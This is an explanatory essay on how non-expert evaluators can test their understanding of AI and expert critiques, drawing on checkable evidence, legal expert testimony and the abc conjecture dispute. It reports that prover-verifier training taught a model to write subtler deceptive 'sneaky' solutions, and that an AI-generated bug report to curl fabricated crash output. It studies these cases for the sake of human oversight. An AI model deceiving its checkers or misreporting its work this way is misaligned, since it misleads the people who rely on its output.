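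Predicting new cases is harder to fake, because the critique doesn't contain the answer. It is also easier to mark, because an evaluator who predicts 20% when the answer is 100% is wrong, however well they express themselves. But a crude rule can produce correct predictions if all the cases are alike.

An evaluator's job is to accept true critiques and reject false ones, so the most direct test is to present a mixture of both. Unlike the other two tests, this one measures whether the evaluator can tell them apart. But if a false critique was made by altering a true one, the altered sentence may read awkwardly or contradict the next one, and the evaluator can reject the critique without understanding the subject.

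One way to test whether an evaluator has understood a critique is to keep the critique the same and change the study, so that the critique's style can't reveal whether it is true. Suppose a critic says that the gap between patients with and without B comes from the way the hospital chose its patients. This is true if the study says the hospital admits only people with A or B, but the same wording is false if the study says the hospital drew its patients from the town by lottery.

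### Twelve critiques and a coin

A researcher could build a test from 12 such cases. Each case has two versions, one that makes the critique true and one that makes it false, and a coin toss decides which version the evaluator sees. The evaluator first reads the explanatory critique of the hospital study, then puts it away and judges the 12 new cases without help. They get no feedback until the end.

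The coin matters because it makes the chance of passing by luck easy to calculate. With 12 cases there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong verdicts for a guesser. In 66 of them exactly ten verdicts are right, in 12 exactly eleven, and in one all twelve:

chance of 10 or more right = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 1.9%

The same figure applies to anyone whose verdicts don't depend on which version they saw. An evaluator who accepts everything, for example, passes only if at least ten of the tosses happen to make the critique true.

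The test is worse at recognising evaluators who do understand. The table assumes that an evaluator is equally likely to be right on each case and that mistakes are independent.

| Chance of judging each critique correctly | Gets at least 10 of 12 | Gets at least 18 of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 25% | 39% |
| 80% | 56% | 81% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |

An evaluator who is right 80% of the time fails the short test almost as often as they pass it. Doubling the number of cases to 24 helps a lot, but if each case takes ten minutes, the longer test takes four hours, which is worthwhile only for someone who reviews regularly.

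A pass is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. An evaluator who gets exactly ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy between about 52% and 98%. If 50 people all guess on the test, one will pass on average. The researcher should therefore look at the whole group's results before drawing conclusions about any one person.

Finding out whether the critique taught the evaluators anything requires a comparison. A random half of them could read only the pointer, which identifies the choice of hospital patients as the problem without explaining why, while the other half reads the full critique. If both halves do equally well, the explanation added nothing, perhaps because the evaluators already knew about selected samples. Asking everyone to give a one-sentence reason for each verdict would also help, since some will reach the right verdict with the wrong argument.

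### Two questions about selected samples

The cases should differ from the hospital study on the surface, and some should defeat the obvious shortcut. Here is one in which the critic is right:

> A school has 1,000 pupils. A summer camp takes every pupil who is strong in music or mathematics, and nobody else. At the camp, 20% of the strong musicians are also strong in mathematics, compared with 100% of the other campers. A teacher concludes that practising music holds pupils back in mathematics. A critic says the camp's way of choosing pupils could produce this gap by itself. Is the critic right?

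Anyone at the camp who isn't a strong musician must be strong in mathematics, or they wouldn't be there. If a school of 1,000 has 100 pupils strong in music, 200 strong in mathematics and 20 strong in both, then 20% of the musicians (20 of 100) and 20% of everyone else (180 of 900) are strong in mathematics. The gap would still appear at the camp, even though there is none in the school as a whole.

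In the second case the critic is wrong:

> A clinic invites everyone in a town who has condition C and a randomly chosen tenth of those who don't. All of them come. The clinic finds that 53% of left-handed patients and 53% of right-handed patients have C. Researchers conclude that C is equally common among left-handed and right-handed people in the town. A critic says the clinic's way of choosing patients has hidden a real difference. Is the critic right?

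The clinic's patients are very unlike the townspeople, of whom C might affect only 10%. But the clinic ignored handedness, so it overrepresented C equally in both groups. If the town had 100 left-handed and 900 right-handed people, with C at 10% in both groups, the clinic would see 10 left-handed people with C and 9 without, and 90 right-handed people with C and 81 without. C would then affect 53% of the patients in each group. If C were more common among left-handed people in the town, it would also be more common among the clinic's left-handed patients, apart from chance variation.

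Given a pair of questions like those about the joint-aspiration and arthritis-clinic studies, an evaluator who learned only that clinic samples mislead will probably get both wrong. One who learned that every selected sample misleads will get the first right and the second wrong. Two questions aren't enough to tell understanding from luck, since someone guessing will get both right a quarter of the time.

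### When nobody has the answer key

All of these tests need someone who knows the right answers. Statisticians can supply them for selected samples, which they understand well, but there is no answer key for a flaw that no expert has confirmed. If the critic marked the test, evaluators would go back to deferring to it, because they would pass by learning to agree with it.

A partial solution is to test whether the evaluator understands the ideas the critique relies on, using cases that experts have settled. If a critic says that a new kind of study suffers from selected samples, the evaluator can first try to spot that problem in older kinds of study. Someone who fails should not judge the new claim. Passing is weaker evidence that they understand the critique, because they still have to combine the ideas correctly. The settled cases are also probably easier than the open one, which may be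 why experts have settled them.

Planting mistakes is another way to get an answer key. A researcher who doesn't know whether the critic's argument is sound can still break one step on purpose, for instance by reversing an inequality or dropping a condition that a later step needs. An evaluator who follows the argument should notice that the step no longer works. This tests whether they understood this particular critique, but not whether they would notice a mistake the critic made itself, which may be subtler than any the researcher planted. The researcher also has to understand the step well enough to know that the change breaks it, which could be hard for some of OpenAI's recent proofs.

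Several evaluators could also judge the claim separately and compare their reasons. Disagreement would show that at least one of them is wrong, though not which one. Agreement would be reassuring if they had studied different explanations, but much less so if they had all learned the subject from the same critic.

Even together, these methods can fail to show whether an evaluator has understood a critique. For example, the mathematicians who disagree about Mochizuki's proof would presumably all pass a test on the settled parts of number theory.

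## When can checkable evidence take the place of understanding?

Teaching an evaluator takes time, and it can be hard to tell whether they have learned anything. A critic can sometimes avoid both problems by supplying evidence the evaluator can check. In the hospital example, an evaluator who reruns the analysis on the whole town can see that the study's conclusion is wrong. They won't learn why from the rerun, so they could easily make the same mistake about the next study.

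Checking still takes some understanding, because the evaluator has to see whether the evidence bears on the claim. Figures for the whole town count against the study's claim that B protects people against A. They wouldn't count against the narrower claim that A is rarer among the hospital's patients with B, which is true. The evaluator also has to judge whether the check tests the right thing and how serious the flaw is. A mistaken remark in a footnote does little harm, but this mistake could do a lot if it led a hospital to stop treating B in order to protect its patients from A.

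### What different checks leave out

Rerunning an analysis can mislead the evaluator if the critic decides how to do it. Suppose an arthritis clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have gout. Rheumatoid arthritis is unrelated to gout and affects half of the patients with gout and half of the others. A critic objects that the 450 patients with neither disease don't belong in the sample, and reruns the analysis without them. Rheumatoid arthritis now affects 50 of the 100 patients with gout and all 450 of the others, so the result seems to depend on who is in the sample. The evaluator can confirm every number and still be wrong to accept the critique, because removing those patients created the difference between the groups.

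A counterexample is harder to manipulate. The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* is false, because *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can confirm this, though it doesn't explain why the formula gives primes for every *n* from 0 to 39. A paper that makes the general claim but uses the formula only for numbers below 40 needs just a small correction.

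A failing test shows that a program did something the tester didn't expect. To call this a flaw, the evaluator has to know what the program is supposed to do. For instance, if a program crashes on an input prohibited in its documentation, its developers may not consider that a bug.

Machine-checked proofs replace more understanding than any other checkable evidence. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks every step, so the evaluator doesn't have to follow any of them. But someone must confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one stated in the paper. A theorem about "every whole number that is both even and odd" is true whatever property it assigns to those numbers, because there are none. Contradictory assumptions in a long theorem have the same effect and are much harder to notice. Even when the theorems match, the proof in Lean may differ from the proof in the paper, as with OpenAI's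 Navier–Stokes solution.

A critic could use Lean to prove the opposite of what a paper claims, which would be very strong evidence of a flaw. If Lean merely rejects one step, that step may be wrong or may only need more detail. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that translating research proofs into a formal language like Lean still takes a lot of work.

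### Fok and Weld's argument

Readers can easily check that a quotation is accurate, but an accurate quotation may prove little. In an example from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a quotation from a trusted source is enough to confirm an AI system's claim that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. But if the system labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, that sentence doesn't confirm the label, because the reviewer may still have gone on to call the film terrible.

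Fok and Weld argue that an AI system's explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their clearest example, an AI system says a maze has a way through, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

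A path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way through, so checking a path can only confirm that there is one. Whether one path is enough also depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and people have to say which is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that they would need to see the shortest path to each.

They support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier experiments, checking in each whether people with explanations did better than both the AI system alone and people alone. They judged that the explanation let people verify the system's answer in five comparisons, and people with explanations did better in all five. People with explanations did better in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence also did better, so the explanation may have added nothing.

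This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and some of their judgments are debatable. One of the five successes is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, whose participants may have beaten the model on exam questions by answering the ones they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. Parrish and colleagues, like Bowman and colleagues, asked people about long texts, but Fok and Weld classified their experiment, which found no benefit, as one without verification.

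The argument covers only single decisions. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help people debug an AI system, audit it or learn from it, so an evaluator who will judge hundreds of similar claims may still be worth teaching. Checking can also require some teaching. Fok and Weld cite the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who listed the conditions one member of a group needs to show the others that an answer is right. One is that the others know enough to recognise a right answer. For a deep flaw, it may be most efficient to teach the evaluator just enough to check the evidence.

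The evidence also doesn't have to reflect how the system reached its answer, so a critic that can detect a flaw but can't explain it might still help by finding a counterexample.

Even a poor adviser is useful if its answers are easy to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time gets help from a system that is right 10% of the time. The person can always tell when the system is right, so together they are right 82% of the time (10% + 80% of the remaining 90%). An evaluator could likewise benefit from a critic that is usually wrong, as long as each check takes little time.

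### Training models to write checkable work

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a language model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became hard to follow. Contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, grew slower and less accurate at judging them.

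The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger one, the prover, wrote the solutions. It earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. They then trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, which made it harder to fool, and repeated the process for several rounds.

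Contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later training rounds, although the training used no human ratings. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the mistakes in the sneaky solutions became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same model played both roles, so training it to write checkable work this way also taught it to deceive better.

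The method also requires problems with known answers. It failed both when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and when the two were equally strong. The contractors presumably understood school mathematics already, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with deep flaws.

Training a model to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

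Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check, without changing the answer. In their experiment, which used older and smaller models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had done got 22.3% right, possibly in part because it could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

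*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related approach, called Self-Proving Models, in which the model must convince a fixed checking program each time it answers. The approach requires that someone be able to write a program that rejects wrong answers from any model, however deceptive. The assurance is weaker when the checker is a person, because people can make mistakes even when the check is spelled out for them.

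### Checking one named error

AI systems can produce far more solutions to hard problems than experts have time to read, and most are wrong. Nie and colleagues therefore want a filter that rejects as many invalid solutions as possible but very few valid ones. They call this one-sided verification.

The program divides the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer reads the whole solution, then smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. The validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. One confirmed serious error is enough to reject the solution.

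The researchers found that judging one named error is easier for a model than judging a whole solution. On research-level mathematics, the same model scored 0.90 on named errors and 0.68 on whole solutions, where 0.5 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that the program rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. In the voting method, the model judges the whole solution 16 times.

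| Problems | Voting | Proposer and validator | With a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Research-level | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Suppose one in 20 solutions to research-level problems is valid, and each method wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. An expert would have to read about 14 solutions to find each valid one with voting, and about nine with the proposer and validator. The savings might be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the cut-off for rejection using the same problems they tested it on.

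Nie and colleagues also used the program with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found errors in all 11, and experts confirmed them. But the main conclusions still held after the errors were corrected, so an evaluator who rejected papers because of confirmed errors would have wrongly rejected all 11.

### Faults in real software

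Maintainers of open-source software regularly have to decide whether faults reported with the help of AI are real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, describes an AI-generated report in his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report included output from a debugging tool that seemed to prove a crash, but the output was made up, the crash did not happen, and the function the report named did not exist. A description of a test is therefore not evidence until someone runs the test.

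In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports of vulnerabilities (faults that attackers could exploit). Fewer than 5% of the reports were proving real, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) quotes Stenberg's rule that nobody should report a bug "unless you understand it - and can reproduce it".

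The share of reports that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities then rose to about 16% by April. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI-assisted reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy.

In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers, which are tests that make a fault appear. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's initial verdicts:

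| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but correctly reported a vulnerability in only five (11%). The team had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a reproducer can show that a fault exists without showing how much it matters. The change suggested in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

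Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects. Among reports that received a verdict, the odds that maintainers confirmed a report were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped reproduce the fault, enough to raise a 50% chance of confirmation to 69%. AI help with writing the report made no significant difference. These are correlations, and faults that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to confirm for other reasons.

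Maintainers also rejected eight of the 34 AI-generated reproducers (24%), compared with 5% of other reproducers. They could confirm a fault without accepting the explanation that came with it. In reports they judged valid, they still rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the suggested fixes.

Many reports never received a clear verdict, including 62% of those about bugs that AI had discovered. Liu and colleagues tried to get clear verdicts more often with 53 reports of their own. Each included a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug. A person had run it on the latest version of the software, and other people had checked that it used the software properly. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, rejected two, and had not reached a clear verdict on the other 14. These results don't show how much of the success came from the reproducers and how much from the human checks.

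The two rejections show that a working demonstration can leave questions about a flaw unsettled. In one case, the maintainers didn't think the weakness was worth fixing. In the other, the failure appeared only when the software ran with error-detecting tools switched on.

### Flaws without a demonstration

Suppose a critic says that a laboratory has chosen a poor research direction. The criticism could be right even if every experiment is sound and every calculation correct. To test it directly, the evaluator would need to know what the laboratory would have discovered by working on something else. The critic could offer smaller claims to check, for example that another group tried the same approach and gave up. But the evaluator would need to know the field to judge whether that group gave up too early.

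When a harm appears only later, the evidence comes too late for the decision. If a drug damages the liver only after ten years, a two-year trial can't show it. The critic could point out that similar drugs have caused such damage, but the evaluator would have to understand whether the similarity matters. A record of accurate predictions could justify deferring to the critic, but it wouldn't confirm that this drug damages the liver.

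Evaluators shouldn't dismiss a claim just because it comes without a demonstration. Stenberg notes that AI systems tend to find problems that no user ever ran into. A team that acted only on reproducible faults could spend months fixing such problems and never address a design that was wrong from the start. Rewarding critics only for flaws that evaluators can check would make this worse, because critics would learn to look for those flaws.

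### Splitting a flaw into small claims

A critic could try to make a deep flaw checkable by dividing it into smaller claims. For the joint-aspiration study of gout and rheumatoid arthritis, these might be:

1. The researchers counted a patient as having gout only if joint aspiration had confirmed it.
2. Rheumatologists perform more joint aspirations than family doctors do.
3. The requirement therefore favours patients of the rheumatology clinic.
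4. Without the requirement, an analysis of all the patients gives a ratio of 1.0.

A quotation from the study can settle the first claim, medical records the second, and a rerun the fourth. Splitting the flaw into four claims has made most of the evaluator's work easier, but they still have to see that the third claim, which combines the first two, follows from them. They also have to understand why the four claims together make the study's result misleading.

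This approach works best when an argument depends on a single wrong step. The evaluator then needs to confirm only that the step is wrong and that the conclusion depends on it. It works worst when every part of a critique is true but the critic combines them wrongly, as in the false critique of the arthritis clinic.

A small part can also look wrong when someone reads it without the rest. Nie and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems raise false alarms for this reason, so their validator always sees the full problem and solution. The full text may not help a person in the same way, because they may not know which part is relevant. Splitting the solutions into smaller parts also stopped helping much after two rounds.

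Several people could share the work. A rheumatologist could check who performs joint aspirations, and a statistician could check how the requirement affects the sample. Neither would need to understand everything, but someone would still have to decide what their answers show together. In mathematics, a computer can also check how the parts fit together if the whole argument is written in a language such as Lean. For the gout study, the critic could combine the answers, but an evaluator who accepted the result would be relying on the critic for the conclusion, even with every part confirmed.

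## How do courts and scholars judge criticism from people who know more?

Courts have long called expert witnesses to supply knowledge that judges and jurors lack, and then asked those same judges and jurors to decide which expert is right. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* recounts that in 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how jurors could choose between two statements based on experience "foreign in kind to their own".

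### Education or deference

An expert witness can teach jurors enough to reason about the evidence themselves, or jurors can take the expert's word. In their 1993 article *The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?*, Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller favoured education, because a trial is supposed to rest on the jury's own judgement.

Allen's *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* (1994) argues that juries can learn what they need. He says that only the jury as a whole has to understand, and that six to twelve randomly chosen people almost always have enough talent among them. He accepts that some new ideas, such as relativity, are extremely hard to grasp, but thinks a case that a jury could not understand would be very rare.

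A jury is more likely than one person to include someone who understands a difficult step. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 10% chance of understanding it, the chance that at least one does is 72%. But the others then have to decide whether to believe that juror, so some of their deference to the expert is only replaced by deference to a fellow juror. An evaluator working alone has no colleague who might understand the step.

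Scott Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), is much more pessimistic. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and twelve non-mathematicians who listen to both and decide who is right. Brewer thinks courts do something disturbingly close to this. Jurors who don't understand the aims and methods of science choose between experts by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls this "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the jurors have no good reason to think they chose correctly. He argues that people whose cases depend on such decisions are entitled to better reasoning, a norm he calls intellectual due process.

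Brewer's standard requires jurors to understand how science works, which is much less demanding than understanding a whole field.

In American patent cases, judges decide what the wording of a patent covers, and many ask for a technology tutorial first. Lawyers or experts from each side explain how the invention works, often with slides or animations, and are supposed to save their arguments for later. Separating teaching from argument seems sensible, since Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned from AI explanations only when no recommendation came with them. Each side can also object if the other slants the lesson. But no one tests the judges afterwards, so the popularity of tutorials isn't evidence that they work.

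### How well judges and jurors do

Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, American federal judges have had to assess whether an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. The Court suggested asking, among other things, whether the theory can be tested and how often the method gives wrong results. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found that most considered these criteria useful, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of either.

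Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) tested judges' decisions more directly by giving 144 Florida judges a description of an expert's study in a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious defect, such as a missing control group. About 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and the quality of the study made no significant difference. In the terms used for AI critics, the judges' discrimination between sound and flawed studies was close to zero.

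Jurors did slightly better in an experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez (2009). The 248 participants rated a study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter could have biased the outcome. A missing control group is probably easier to spot than a confound, because recognising a confound takes some idea of what else could have produced the result.

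Joel Cooper and colleagues (1996) had mock jurors watch experts testify about whether a chemical had caused an illness. The expert's credentials influenced jurors when the testimony was complicated, but had little effect when it was simple. Jurors seem to have judged the content when they could follow it and deferred to the expert's credentials when they couldn't.

These experiments used short summaries or videos, whereas real trials allow cross-examination and deliberation. But the legal scholar Erica Beecher-Monas argues that many judges in real cases rely on convenient rules with little scientific basis, and so reject uncontroversial science and admit evidence without scientific support.

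In *The Consensus Rule*, Edward Cheng questions whether courts should ask non-experts to make these judgements. He proposes that courts instead ask what the relevant experts believe, which is easier to find out than whether the experts are right. This would work for an AI critic that repeats a well-known objection, but not for a flaw the critic has only just reported, because there is no expert consensus on it yet.

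### Goldman's novice and two experts

If education fails, a novice may still have good reasons to trust one expert over another. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

A novice may be able to check an argument's premises and see that they support the conclusion, which is what confirmation means for an evaluator. A novice who can't do this can still compare how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also considers speed and smoothness as signs of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can be quick and smooth without knowing more. Both signs are nearly worthless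 with an AI critic, which is fast and fluent even when it is wrong. Unanswered objections are better evidence, but an evaluator who hears from only one critic never sees any.

Credentials depend on the people who give them. An AI critic's nearest equivalent to a credential is a benchmark score or an expert appraisal, and both are usually based on flaws that experts could already confirm.

A critic's interests are often easier to discover than its expertise. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. An AI critic's training may have rewarded it for convincing people, even though it has no salary to protect. An evaluator can also ask whether the company that built the critic sells the work under review.

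Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice in 2000 can't work out whether a predicted eclipse in Santa Fe will happen on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it does. Similarly, a novice can see that a mechanic's repairs keep working. A novice can tell from such successes that someone has specialist knowledge without having to acquire it.

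A track record is easier to collect for an AI critic than for a human witness. Goldman points out that jurors can't collect an expert's track record themselves, but developers can run the same critic on thousands of settled cases in a day. The record is still only as relevant as those cases, and an update to the model can make it out of date.

### When several critics agree

An evaluator who doubts one critic may ask a second. The second critic's agreement may or may not add evidence, depending on how it came to agree. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

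He shows this with the rule for updating odds. When two critics object to a piece of work:

odds of a flaw after both object = odds before × [P(first objects | flawed) / P(first objects | sound)] × [P(second objects | flawed, first objects) / P(second objects | sound, first objects)]

If the second critic is just as likely to follow the first when the work is sound as when it is flawed, the last ratio is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the second critic follows the first only 40% of the time.

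In the earlier example, the critic objected to 80% of flawed studies and 20% of sound ones, so one objection raised the chance of a flaw from 10% to 31%. The table shows how much an objection from a second critic adds. The middle row assumes that, of the studies the first critic objects to, the second also objects to 90% of the flawed ones and 75% of the sound ones.

| Second critic | Chance of a flaw after both object |
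|---|---|
| Always repeats the first | 31% |
| Makes many of the same mistakes | 35% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 64% |

Critics trained on much the same text, or on each other's output, probably belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Li and colleagues saw a similar overlap in language models' estimates of how hard exam questions are. Using critics from different companies may help, but they could still make the same mistakes. Developers could measure the overlap by checking how often two critics make the same false claim about sound work.

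David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement might be evidence about an expert if they are good at choosing whom to follow and many of them chose that expert. But this doesn't help much with two copies of a model, because neither chose to agree with the other.

### The abc dispute

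A long dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory shows what can happen when experts explain a deep flaw to other experts. The conjecture is about whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c* and no common factor. If *d* is the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, then *d* is usually larger than *c*. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the only primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6. The conjecture is that such exceptions are limited: for any ε above zero, only finitely many triples have *c* > *d*^(1+ε).

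In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University claimed a proof. It filled more than 500 pages across four papers and used his own theory, called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Few people could read it. Ivan Fesenko, a mathematician who supports the theory, estimated that even an expert in a neighbouring field would need about 500 hours to do so. That is more than eight times the 58 hours needed to teach someone 500 missing components in the earlier illustration.

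O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, objected within months that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. By that rule, a critic would be responsible for explaining a flaw. The rule is a good way to settle who should do the explaining, but not whether the flaw is real, since a correct objection may be badly explained.

In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They then wrote a report locating the problem in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The argument there compares quantities measured in several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that if the copies are matched up consistently, the comparison no longer gives a useful inequality.

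The objection is roughly like the problem of comparing prices in two currencies. If one item costs 8 units of the first currency and another costs 20 units of the second, we can't tell which is cheaper without an exchange rate. If one unit of the first currency is worth 2.5 of the second, the prices are equal.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory. In his view, they had simplified it by treating copies as identical when the argument depends on keeping them distinct. The objection is hard for outsiders to judge because they would need a simplified version to follow the dispute, and the two sides disagree about whether the simplification is legitimate.

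Mochizuki was chief editor of the journal that accepted the papers in 2020, and his own institute published it. The journal said he had taken no part in the review. Peter Woit's blog post *Latest on abc* (2020) calls it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintain that it is flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. Kiran Kedlaya, who had worked hard for several years to verify the proof, said that opinion among mathematicians had hardly changed since 2018.

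Most mathematicians side with Scholze and Stix, but an outsider shouldn't count each mathematician's agreement as separate evidence. Many have never studied the papers and may be relying on the two critics' reputation. Kedlaya's opinion should count for more because he had tried to verify the proof himself.

### The dispute in 2026

Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still considers the conjecture open and Mochizuki's theory flawed, and that hardly any expert wants to discuss it. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring people together. He says the situation has a social side as well as a technical one. Kirti Joshi has made a rival claim, and *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* mentions Joshi's work on the conjecture.

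Both sides might accept the result of a computer check. In an October 2025 report, Mochizuki answered a critical article and described progress towards formalising IUT in the style of Lean. ZEN University in Japan has also started a project to verify the theory by computer. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, calls the theory "vast and complex" in the university's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification*.

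Project LANA presented its first findings, including how they relate to Scholze and Stix's report, on 17 July 2026, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). LANA Project's *Project LANA Interim Report on IUT Theory* (2026) isolates a compatibility problem between two constructions, one made directly and one reached by a longer route through the theory. The problem lies between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, the part of the argument that Scholze and Stix had questioned eight years earlier.

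Other famous problems have gone much faster. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Brewer's twelve non-mathematicians would therefore no longer have to choose between the experts. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that people still have to test AI-written Lean code before they rely on it.

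Those checks are fast, but they help little with abc until someone can write the disputed step in Lean. If a translator has to guess what Mochizuki means and the step then fails, Mochizuki can say that the translation is wrong. A completed Lean proof would settle whether the conjecture is true, but a failed attempt might not resolve the dispute.

### Errors that AI systems report in papers

Errors in published papers are usually much easier to confirm. Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). Most of the mistakes were minor. The researchers had restricted the checker to objective mistakes, such as those in formulas, calculations and tables, so an expert could often confirm one by redoing the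 algebra or comparing two numbers.

Models did far worse with serious errors in a study by Guijin Son and colleagues (2025). Son's team collected 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its reports matched a known error. These results aren't directly comparable with Bianchi's, because Son's scoring counted a report as wrong if it described a real mistake that wasn't on the list, while Bianchi's experts could confirm any mistake. The models and the kinds of error also differed.

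Neither result shows how well people judge such reports. Bianchi's experts saw only the checker's actual reports, so we don't know how often they would have confirmed a convincing false claim.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, avoided the need for expert confirmation by inserting contradictions into 257 conference papers, which gave them 1,164 test cases. They used another AI model, OpenAI's o3, to check whether each review had found the contradiction. Authors who had used their reviewing system told them it was useful, but disagreed most with the weaknesses it reported. Teo and colleagues note that authors often react this way to human reviewers too. Authors know their paper better than anyone but would also rather not find a flaw in it, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the system was wrong.

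An AI review can also seem to explain more than a human one while missing the more important problem. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. The AI reviews asked deeper explanatory questions and argued more explicitly, but human reviewers more often identified higher-order weaknesses, such as problems with a paper's contribution or how it framed its question. Telling the model to focus on what experts care about closed some of the gap, but mainly strengthened the AI reviews' existing tendencies. The study compared the kinds of criticism in the reviews and didn't establish which criticisms were correct.

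### What is different for a paid evaluator

A court hears from two sides that each want to expose the other's mistakes, while an evaluator usually hears from one critic. Developers could add a second AI system to defend the work, which would give the evaluator some of the benefit of cross-examination. However, two systems with similar training might overlook the same problem.

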